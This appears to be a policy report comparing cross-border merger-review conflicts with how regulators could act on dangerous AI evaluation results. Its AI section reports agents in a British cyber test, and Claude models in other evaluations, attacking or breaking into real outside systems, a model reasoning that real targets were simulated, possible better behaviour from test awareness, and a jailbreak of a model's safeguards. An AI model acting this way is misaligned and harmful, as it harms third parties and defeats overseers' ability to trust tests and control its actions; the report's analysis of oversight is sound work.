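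American and European officials interviewed several witnesses together and stayed in contact until the day of the Commission's decision. Majoras, then the Justice Department's deputy head of antitrust, described the American side of the case in *GE-Honeywell* (2001). Her department interviewed more than 75 witnesses and found two limited problems, in military helicopter engines and in repairs to certain Honeywell engines. On 2 May it agreed to let the merger proceed if GE sold Honeywell's helicopter engine business and authorised a new repair company (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in Merger Between General Electric and Honeywell*, 2001). On 16 May Canada's authority told the companies that it would not challenge the deal either.

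The Commission sent its objections on 8 May. Its most controversial theory concerned bundling, which means selling different products together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that airlines order 100 aircraft, each needing engines and avionics. Engines for one aircraft cost $10 million from GE or a rival, and avionics cost $3 million from Honeywell or a rival. GE makes $3 million in profit on each set of engines, and Honeywell makes $1 million on each set of avionics. After the merger, GE offers $0.5 million off to airlines that buy both, and some of them switch.

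| What the airline buys | Aircraft before the discount | Aircraft after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| GE engines and Honeywell avionics | 40 | 60 |
| GE engines and a rival's avionics | 20 | 10 |
| A rival's engines and Honeywell avionics | 20 | 10 |
| A rival's engines and a rival's avionics | 20 | 20 |

GE earns $30 million from selling engines for ten more aircraft and $10 million from selling avionics for ten more. The discount costs $0.5 million on each of 60 aircraft, or $30 million, so the merged company is $10 million better off. Before the merger, neither company had a reason to make this offer alone. GE would have spent $30 million on discounts to earn $30 million, and Honeywell would have spent $30 million to earn $10 million.

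Airlines save $30 million at first, but the rival engine makers and the rival avionics makers each lose a quarter of their sales. The European Commission argued in its decision on the merger, *Case No COMP/M.2220* (2001), that such rivals could not match the package. They would have less money to invest in new products and might eventually leave the market. If they did, and the merged company then charged $1 million more per aircraft than the original price, airlines buying 100 aircraft would pay an extra $100 million.

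The Commission also considered stricter forms of bundling, in which GE would refuse to sell its products separately or design them to work only with each other. Another part of the theory was that GE's finance arm, GE Capital, could fund large discounts and risky projects. GE's leasing company, GECAS, bought aircraft with GE engines and could start to insist on Honeywell equipment too.

On the day of the prohibition, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division objected that antitrust laws "protect competition, not competitors" (James (2001), in *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Charles A. James on the EU's Decision*). American officials also argued that low prices were good for airlines and that harm would come only if rivals left. Majoras thought this unlikely because the rivals included large, profitable companies, and because Boeing and Airbus had good reason to keep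 several suppliers in business. She argued that an authority would have to estimate the size of the early savings, the likelihood and timing of the rivals' exit, and how much prices would rise afterwards. In the invented example, the airlines gain overall if the rivals never leave, so whether they are harmed depends on such estimates.

Patterson and Shapiro (2002), in *Transatlantic Divergence in GE/Honeywell*, made the same objection more sharply. They complained that the Commission had never measured the harm to rivals and had treated lower prices as a reason to block the deal. They had been GE's American antitrust lawyer and its economic expert, so they were defending arguments they had already made to the Commission. But the Commission's text supports their first complaint. The Commission acknowledged that economists disagreed about the bundling model one of GE's opponents had submitted,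 and decided it did not need to rely on any particular model.

The authorities also disagreed about how powerful GE already was. The Commission relied on GE's 65% share of outstanding engine orders for aircraft still in production, a figure that included all the engines made by GE's joint venture with the French company Snecma. The Justice Department pointed out that much of that share came from a single contract to supply the Boeing 737. Without the 737, GE's share fell to 44%, against 27% for Rolls-Royce and 23% for Pratt & Whitney.

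These differences led the authorities to make very unequal demands. The American remedy required GE to sell a business with revenues of about $200 million a year. In June, CNNfn's *GE-Honeywell woes grow* (2001) cited a newspaper report that Commission staff wanted GE to sell businesses with revenues of $6 billion, more than half of Honeywell's aerospace division. GE offered less, and on 3 July the Commission prohibited the merger because the offer did not resolve its concerns (European Commission, 2001).

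GE and Honeywell went to court. *Court of First Instance Upholds Prohibition of General Electric/Honeywell* (Goodman, 2006) explains that on 14 December 2005 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the prohibition but rejected much of the Commission's reasoning. The judges found that the Commission had not shown that GE would have an incentive to bundle engines and avionics, because different customers often chose the two products and Snecma would not want to give up profits on the joint venture's engines to help sell Honeywell's avionics. The Commission had also failed to consider that EU law on abuse of dominance might deter GE from bundling. The judges found similar gaps in the Commission's argument that GECAS would promote Honeywell equipment.

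The European judges upheld the prohibition because of ordinary overlaps between the two companies' products. GE and Honeywell were the only suppliers of engines for large regional jets, and the merger would also have created dominant positions in engines for corporate jets and in small gas turbines for ships. They held that each of these findings was enough to justify the prohibition. Majoras had criticised the Commission's theories about bundling and GE's finances at length but had not discussed the overlap in regional jet engines. The public argument between Washington and Brussels was therefore mostly about the part of the decision that the judges later rejected.

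The judgment came more than four years after the companies had given up the merger, so it could influence only later cases. By then the EU had changed its rules. In 2003 the Commission appointed a chief competition economist, and since May 2004 EU law has prohibited mergers that significantly impede effective competition, even if they do not create or strengthen a dominant position. This test is closer to the American one. The Commission can still object to bundling, but after the judgment it needs convincing evidence that the merged company would bundle its products and that this would harm competition.

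### Microsoft and Activision

Microsoft announced in January 2022 that it would buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of the *Call of Duty* video games, for $68.7 billion. Microsoft makes the Xbox console, which competes with Sony's PlayStation. The company was also an early leader in cloud gaming, where a game runs on a distant server and the player streams it over the internet.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began an in-depth investigation in September 2022, and the Commission followed in November. In December the FTC challenged the deal before its own administrative judge. All three authorities worried at first that Microsoft would withhold *Call of Duty* from PlayStation or from rival cloud services. The CMA dropped its concern about consoles in March 2023, after new evidence suggested that Microsoft would lose money by withholding the game from PlayStation owners.

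On 26 April 2023 the CMA prohibited the merger because of its likely effect on cloud gaming. It estimated that Microsoft already had 60–70% of the world's cloud gaming market. Microsoft had offered to license Activision's games to competing cloud services for ten years, but the CMA thought the offer did not cover enough kinds of service. It also did not want to spend a decade supervising the licences in a quickly changing market.

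On 15 May the Commission accepted a similar ten-year licence. Consumers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could use any cloud service to stream Activision games they had bought, and the services would not have to pay Microsoft to offer them. The Commission thought this would leave cloud gaming more competitive than before the merger. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, replied that the British, American and European authorities all agreed that the original deal would harm cloud gaming, but that the Commission's remedy would let Microsoft set the terms of the market for ten years. Less is public about what the authorities told each other than in the two aerospace cases, but they plainly disagreed much more about the remedy than about the harm.

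In June the FTC asked a federal court in California to stop the companies from completing the deal while the agency's own case continued. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused in July. Microsoft had promised to keep *Call of Duty* on PlayStation for ten years and had signed agreements to bring it to Nintendo consoles and several cloud services. From this evidence, she concluded that the merger would probably give more people access to the game.

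This left Britain as the main obstacle. In August Microsoft proposed a new deal in which the French publisher Ubisoft would buy the cloud streaming rights outside the European Economic Area to Activision's existing games and those released over the next fifteen years. Ubisoft would then decide which cloud services could offer them there. The CMA approved the new deal on 13 October 2023, and the companies completed it the same day. A federal appeals court upheld Corley's decision in May 2025, and the FTC dropped its case later that month.

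Players in Germany therefore came under the Commission's remedy, while the restructuring Microsoft offered the CMA covered players in Japan, Brazil and the United States. Microsoft could have waited for its appeal in Britain, but the merger agreement was about to expire, and a partial sale was a faster way to satisfy the CMA.

### Why the strictest authority decides

Companies can rarely leave one large market out of a global merger, because a factory or a patent cannot have a different owner in each country. In 1997 the European Commission could fine companies up to 10% of their combined worldwide turnover if they completed a merger it had prohibited. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas had a combined turnover of about ECU 28 billion (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro), so their fine could have reached ECU 2.8 billion.

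An approval has no comparable effect abroad. The FTC's decision to clear Boeing's merger did not bind the Commission, but the Commission's objections led Boeing to give up exclusive rights under contracts with three American airlines.

The risk to a merger grows with the number of authorities that must approve it. Suppose ten authorities review a merger and each has a 2% chance of blocking it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten approve it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the merger has about an 18% chance of being blocked. For a simpler deal, where each authority has only a 0.2% chance of blocking it, the chance that all ten approve it is about 98%.

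In practice, authorities' decisions are correlated, because they examine the same companies, often read the same documents, and talk to each other. A merger with a 2% risk of failing at each of ten authorities would succeed 82% of the time if they decided independently, and 98% of the time if they always reached the same decision. Under these assumptions, a real merger's chance of success lies between the two, and closer cooperation should usually move it towards 98%.

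The same rule protects consumers from harmful mergers. Suppose three authorities review a merger that would raise prices everywhere, and each has a 30% chance of missing the problem. The chance that all three miss it is 2.7% (0.3³) if they decide independently, but 30% if they always agree. Cooperation that makes authorities agree more often helps companies with harmless mergers, but it makes a shared mistake more likely, unless the authorities learn enough from each other to make fewer mistakes.

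Majoras complained that when one jurisdiction blocks a merger on a doubtful theory, consumers everywhere lose its benefits. That is a fair objection to a mistaken prohibition, but a mistaken approval can also hurt foreign consumers, especially in small countries whose authorities could not realistically stop a global merger themselves.

### Conflicts over Google, cartels and trade

Authorities also disagree about whether powerful companies have abused their position. In January 2013 the FTC closed an investigation of Google's search results because it thought Google had changed them mainly to improve its service. The Commission pursued similar complaints and fined Google in 2017 over its price comparison service. A merged company can seldom obey two conflicting merger decisions, but Google could change its search results only in Europe.

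The two sides have since moved closer on whether Google broke the law, but less on what to do about it. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its contracts with makers of Android phones, and Google later began offering new Android users in Europe a choice of search engine. In August 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through contracts with phone makers. A year later he ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. In 2025 another American judge and the Commission ruled against Google over the technology that places advertisements on websites. The Commission fined it €2.95 billion. The Justice Department could not seek a fine in its civil case, and asked the court to order Google to sell its advertising exchange.

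Private lawsuits can cause conflict even when authorities agree. In the 1990s the world's main vitamin producers ran a cartel, which authorities in several countries punished. Buyers from Australia, Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine then sued for triple damages in the United States. Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and other governments opposed them in the Supreme Court. They argued that a company might not confess to a cartel in Berlin if it then had to pay triple damages in Washington to buyers from around the world. The American government made a similar argument about its own leniency programme.

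In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that foreign buyers could not sue under American antitrust law if their losses abroad were independent of a cartel's effects in the United States. The justices were concerned about interfering with other countries' enforcement. The case shows that an authority can weaken a foreign leniency programme without meaning to, because its country's courts offer larger damages.

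Merger reviews can also become caught up in trade disputes. In 2016, the American chip company Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, for $38 billion, later raised to about $44 billion. By early 2018, eight of the nine jurisdictions whose approval it needed had agreed. The ninth, China, had still not decided by July, when it and the United States were imposing tariffs on each other. Qualcomm dropped the deal and paid NXP $2 billion. Chinese officials said that the case had nothing to do with trade and that Qualcomm's proposed remedies were inadequate. In August 2023, Intel abandoned its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower after waiting 18 months for Chinese approval.

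The timing was more suggestive when the American software company Synopsys bought Ansys for about $35 billion. In late May 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software, Synopsys's main business, to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, and China approved the merger less than two weeks later. Like many competition authorities, China's attached conditions to its approval, in this case about contracts with Chinese customers, so the decision was not only about trade negotiations. But a company in that position cannot tell whether better evidence about competition would speed up its case.

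The US government has explicitly linked trade to antitrust. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that discriminate against American technology companies. Two months later the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms, and the White House called the fines extortion. After the Google fine in September, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs. In December the US trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change course.

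The Commission issued these fines anyway, although news reports said its trade commissioner's concerns had delayed the Google fine by a few days. Threats like these could still have effects that outsiders cannot see, such as a smaller fine or an investigation that never starts.

### What caused the conflicts

Differences in the law explain much of the conflict in the Boeing case. The American and European authorities agreed that McDonnell Douglas was weak, but they reached different conclusions because American law focused on the competition that would disappear and EU law on the power that Boeing would gain. Differences in procedure also mattered. Majoras and GE's advisers both thought American officials were more cautious about speculative theories because, unlike the Commission, they had to be ready to persuade a judge before they could block a merger.

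Differences between US and EU law explain less of the conflict over GE than American officials suggested at the time. The EU's judges faulted the Commission's analysis of bundling, which they would have had little reason to do if EU law had simply been more hostile to the practice. They mostly found too little evidence, a problem that better economic work or more demanding internal review could have reduced.

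Some conflicts arise because a merger has different effects in different places. In December 2011 the Justice Department agreed to let the stock exchange operators Deutsche Börse and NYSE Euronext merge if they sold a stake in an American exchange. The Commission prohibited the deal in February 2012 because the companies' exchanges handled more than 90% of worldwide exchange trading in European financial derivatives. Both authorities could have been right, since they were protecting different customers. Differences in local effects cannot explain the two aerospace cases, because aircraft makers sell the same products worldwide and the authorities treated the markets as global.

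Disagreement about remedies is often easier to resolve, as Microsoft's restructured deal showed. Authorities can also ask for different remedies without contradicting each other when a merger does different harm in different places. When the brewer AB InBev bought SABMiller in 2016, each authority dealt with its own beer market. AB InBev agreed to sell SABMiller's share of a joint venture in the United States, most of SABMiller's European beer business and its stake in a Chinese brewer.

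National interest is the hardest cause to prove, because officials rarely admit to it. The Boeing case gives some grounds to suspect both sides. President Clinton praised the merger for its benefits to American defence and employment, and the Commission's decision helped Airbus, which was partly owned by European governments. But the FTC rejected the argument for approving a merger to create a national champion as "almost certainly a delusion". It also gave detailed evidence of McDonnell Douglas's weakness, which the Commission largely accepted.

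There is only weak evidence for the accusation, made by some American commentators, that the Commission blocked GE's merger to protect European companies. Several of the rivals that stood to lose from the merger were American, including Rockwell Collins, BF Goodrich and Pratt & Whitney's parent company, and GE's partner Snecma was French. The Commission has also blocked mergers that European governments wanted. In 2019 it prohibited Germany's Siemens from combining its rail business with France's Alstom, even though the German and French governments supported creating a European champion.

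### How often authorities conflict

Famous conflicts make disagreement between authorities seem more common than it is. Before the Commission prohibited GE's merger in 2001, it had blocked only one merger between American companies, WorldCom and Sprint, and its decisions had tended to match American ones (European Sources Online's *EU prohibits US merger, July 2001* (2001)). The Justice Department had also opposed the merger of WorldCom and Sprint.

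Companies have notified the Commission of more than 9,000 mergers since 1990, and it has prohibited just over thirty, or about 0.4%. Many of these prohibitions involved mainly European companies, or deals that other authorities also opposed, so the number of outright conflicts with another large jurisdiction must be smaller. Even ten would be only about 0.1% of notified mergers.

That figure understates the risk for a company with a difficult merger, because most notified mergers are easy. In 2019, 78% of EU merger cases went through the simplified procedure. If the same share of the 9,000 mergers raised no serious concern, about 2,000 would have needed closer examination, and ten conflicts would be 0.5% of those. The count also omits mergers that companies abandon because they expect a prohibition. Amazon gave up its purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot in January 2024 because of the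 Commission's objections, although the CMA had cleared it the previous June.

The evidence therefore supports a rate of conflicting decisions well below 1% for all reviewed mergers. For large mergers that several authorities investigate in depth, the rate is probably a few per cent, but this is a rough estimate. A better estimate would require a list of every merger that at least two authorities had examined closely, including those that companies abandoned.

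Some of these disagreements are legitimate. Majoras, one of the Commission's strongest critics, accepted that the EU was entitled to make and interpret its own laws and that the American way was not always best. Voters in different countries may reasonably disagree about how much risk of future harm to accept in return for lower prices today. Disagreement can also expose mistakes. After the GE case, American officials and economists publicly challenged the Commission's reasoning, European judges found serious errors in it, and the Commission had to produce better evidence in later cases.

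## What happens when an AI evaluation calls for action

An AI institute that finds a dangerous model usually has to persuade the developer, a regulator or a minister to act, whereas a competition authority can act against a harmful merger itself. The European Commission can now order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. No British authority has a comparable power, and the US government has had to use export controls instead.

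### The British testing incident

On 28 July 2026, the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation. Some of the agents in the test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

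The institute found no evidence of real harm, though it said several cases had come close. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

Before publishing its report on 4 August, the institute notified GitHub, the software platform involved, and contacted other affected parties. It was also working with both developers and planned an independent review by METR. The report names no regulator or foreign institute among the parties contacted. In September, Narayan told Parliament about the incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

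On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. For the institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

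XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was due to better training or a greater awareness of being tested. The cause matters when deciding whether a newer model is safe. Better training should also improve a model's behaviour in ordinary use, but a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

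### What each jurisdiction's law allows

The table shows who could act on a serious finding in December 2026 under AI-specific laws and American export controls. General laws, such as those on data protection and computer crime, also apply.

| Jurisdiction | Who must hear of a serious incident | Who can demand more evidence | Who can order a fix or restrict the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Office | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Commission |
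| United Kingdom | Nobody | Nobody; the institute relies on consent | Nobody |
| United States (federal) | Nobody, though some developers have promised to report | Nobody; the institute relies on agreements | The Commerce Department can restrict foreign access |
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general, when investigating a violation | Nobody; the attorney general can seek penalties |
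| New York, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general, when investigating a violation | Nobody; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| South Korea | The science ministry receives developers' safety results | The science ministry | The science ministry can order a company to correct a violation |

### The EU's powers

Suppose the model that took control of a simulated water plant in a British test is now on sale in Europe, and the EU classes it as carrying systemic risk. Its developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Signatories to the EU's code of practice have two to fifteen days to do so, depending on the harm. But a dangerous test result is not an incident if nobody has been hurt. The AI Office might learn of the result from the risk report that signatories submit for each model, or from a formal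 alert by the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The Commission can then request documents and information by a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can require access to the model through the developer's usual interface or by other technical means, including source code.

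If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding, as it did with Boeing's in 1997.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading answers, refuses access or fails to carry out a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

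The Commission could probably use these powers to ask about the British incident. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of organisations, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, which the company offers worldwide. The AI Office would not need the British institute's file, because it could demand Anthropic's records and run its own tests.

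### The Commission's planned investigations

The EU's first cases concern other incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cyber evaluations. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some with internet access. After finding a fourth incident in August, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An outside partner had built all four tests and told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet.

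Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

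On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) would confirm only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisation based in the EU.

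The companies' most obvious defence is that the incidents happened during research. The AI Act does not apply to the research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. This exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A test in which an agent reaches the internet because of a configuration error does not fit that definition well, so several lawyers have argued that the Act does not cover the incidents.

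People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support, because it obliges developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That duty would achieve little if the exemption covered everything a developer did before release.

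The answer may depend on which models were involved. Anthropic's fourth incident concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the exemption would be a stronger defence there than for a model already on sale. The exemption is weaker for the British institute's test of Mythos 5, which took place several weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. But a government institute ran that test under conditions that no customer could buy, so it would be hard to blame Anthropic for its setup.

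The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that took place before it gained its enforcement powers. Both companies' incidents happened before then, although developers' duties have applied since August 2025. This defence would not protect them if they had given incomplete answers to the October requests. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on either question.

### Britain, South Korea and the American states

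The British government can still only appeal to developers. In October, Narayan told them that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The Cabinet Office said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime around it, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human control. These changes might require operators to report an attack by an AI agent, but would not necessarily require a developer to fix its model.

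South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations to assess and reduce the models' risks, and to submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the country. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to investigate and order the company to stop or correct the violation. The ministry makes these decisions, and the Korean institute can supply the technical evidence. But the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

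California's SB 53 also took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, but the state cannot order them to withdraw a model.

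The British incident would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The agents in the British test injured nobody and did not target their developers. Unusually, California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a foreign institute could presumably report a more serious case. The state can pass reports on to the federal government and to its own agencies, but the law does not mention sharing them with other countries.

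New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators replaced it with rules closer to California's.

### How the United States restricted Fable 5

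The United States had no federal law on frontier models, but its government still made Anthropic take two of them offline. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

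The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. The department did not publish the order, the standard of evidence or any appeal process. By contrast, when the European Commission blocks a merger, the companies receive written reasons and can challenge them in court.

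Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It said several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the one attack demonstration. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, the president's adviser, said the government had warned Anthropic and the company's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because no agreed scale existed for how serious a safeguard failure has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since started drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

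Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The American AI institute tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

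This is the clearest example so far of a test result leading to a restriction and then to a fix. It took only three weeks, while an in-depth merger review usually takes months. But the order on foreign access also cut off Americans, and foreign governments had no formal role in a decision that affected their citizens.

### When authorities disagree about a model

AI institutes do not approve or reject models, so they cannot contradict each other as merger authorities can. A conflict is more likely when one institute publishes a reassuring report on a model that another country restricts. The Fable 5 case came close to this, though within a single department. According to Anthropic, the American institute's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Their parent department had restricted the model while the old safeguards were in place.

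If the British institute finds no serious danger in a model but the Commission orders its developer to withdraw it, the developer could block European customers and continue to serve British ones, provided the model runs on its own or a partner's servers. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. People in France and Germany could still use it. Companies can seldom exclude one country from a global merger in this way, so the strictest authority usually decides the outcome.

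For some AI risks, however, the most permissive authority may matter more. Blocking a model in the EU protects people there if the danger is bad medical advice, but if the model can disable water plants, a criminal in a country where it is still on sale could attack one in Rotterdam. The Commission would have deprived European users of the model without removing the danger. Cautious governments therefore have a stronger reason to share their evidence than merger authorities do, because they need to persuade more permissive governments.

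A strict authority can still influence a model abroad. A developer may prefer to fix one version for everyone instead of maintaining two, especially when the fix takes little work. Anthropic shipped its new filter with Fable 5 worldwide, although only the American government had acted.

Correction is much harder when a model's weights can be downloaded. The Commission could order a developer to recall an open-weight model, and the developer could delete the files from its website and ask hosting platforms to do the same. But people who had already downloaded the model could keep using and copying it. Licence terms don't solve this problem. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, excluded people and companies based in the EU, but they could obtain a copy from someone else. *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* points out that American export controls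 also cannot reach comparable open-weight models from China. Governments therefore need to resolve any disagreement about an open-weight model before its release.

Even a decision made before release could come too late, which seldom happens in merger review. The AI incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing and development, so a ban on releasing the models would not have prevented them. Narayan said that good security practice and thorough monitoring almost certainly would have. Few laws deal with the stage before release. California requires large developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but it cannot order them to change how they contain those models.

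### Should institutes stay apart from enforcement?

People who want to separate testing from enforcement worry that developers will show less to officials who can fine them. Germany is debating this as it sets up its own institute. Wählisch reports that Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants a narrow research body with no role in regulation.

Wählisch worries that research may lead to "zero changes". Companies can mention government testing in their reports without revealing what the testers found or whether the institute was satisfied with the response. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction, and when the institute must involve the federal cyber-security office, the Federal Network Agency or the EU's AI Office.

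Recent events only partly support the argument about access. Britain's institute has no enforcement powers, but that did not guarantee it access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it. The White House had asked developers to let American testers go first, so the decision was probably not a reaction to the incident report. In the American case, Anthropic responded to a severe restriction by promising the government more early access, staff time and computing power for testing. It also called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

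On the other hand, when the AI Office relied on voluntary cooperation, it received documents that it considered insufficient. Developers may have been more guarded because the Office was about to gain the power to fine them, or they may have thought they had sent enough. These are only a few cases, and each has other explanations, but the worry about access applies mainly where testing is voluntary.

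Governments can also separate evaluation from enforcement and still require a reply to each finding. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. The transport department, which can act through the aviation regulator, must reply to each recommendation within 90 days. A similar rule for AI would let an institute remain a research body while requiring a ministry or regulator to say publicly whether it would act. Ninety days would be too long for a model that is about to be released, so the deadline would have to be days or weeks.

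The Fable 5 case had a similar division of labour. The American institute tested the safeguards, and the Commerce Department decided on the restriction. South Korea's law would allow the same arrangement. Britain has a well-staffed institute but no public body with the power to act on its findings.

### Asking a foreign authority to act

Positive comity, in which one authority asks another to take up a case under its own law, might help fill this gap. In the competition cases, the requesting agency had powers but could not easily reach evidence abroad. The British institute would instead have evidence but no powers. If it found a serious danger in a model on sale in Europe, it could ask the AI Office to investigate.

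The institute could make the request without including any confidential material. It could name the model, describe the type of danger and suggest a test, and the AI Office could then use its own powers to obtain the evidence. This would avoid most of the confidentiality problems of sharing a full evaluation file. The AI Office could act on such a request today without an agreement, but an agreement could require it to answer, perhaps within the 14 days that the competition authorities' 2020 model agreement sets as a target.

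The AI Office could still act only if the model fell under the AI Act and posed a systemic risk in the EU, so a request about an unreleased model might fail because of the research exemption. Such formal requests are rare even among competition authorities, and an AI institute would also risk its relationship with the developer. Even if the request left out confidential details, the developer would learn that the institute's tests could lead to a European fine. The institute's contract with the developer might also forbid it to use what it had learned for this purpose.

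The institute could reduce that risk by first giving the developer a short time to fix the problem, and by telling every developer in advance under what conditions it would ask a foreign authority to act. It could also leave the request to a minister, which would separate the scientific finding from the decision to seek enforcement.

The United States would be a less useful partner than the EU for such requests. If the British government asked the Commerce Department to restrict a dangerous American model, the department's main tool would be an export control, which could cut off British users and leave American ones with access. The EU can order a developer to reduce a model's risk, and the fix would probably reach Britain too. But a European sales ban would leave the unchanged model on sale in Britain.

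## Why procedures converge more easily than decisions

Without a treaty, competition authorities agreed on much of the procedure for reviewing mergers, but they sometimes reached opposite decisions on the same merger. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one explanation. Two agencies usually both gain from using the same procedure, but reaching the same decision on a case may harm the people one of them has to protect.

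### Choosing a filing form

Suppose the agencies of countries A and B use different merger filing forms. Switching to a new common form would cost each country €1 million. If both switch, each saves €4 million because companies and officials no longer work with two sets of documents. The table gives A's net gain first and B's second, in millions of euros.

| | B switches | B keeps its old form |
|---|---|---|
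| A switches | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| A keeps its old form | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. Here, one equilibrium is for both agencies to switch to the common form, since either would then give up €3 million by going back alone. The other is for both to keep their old forms, since either would lose €1 million by switching alone. Both prefer the common form, but they can get stuck with the old ones while each waits for the other to switch.

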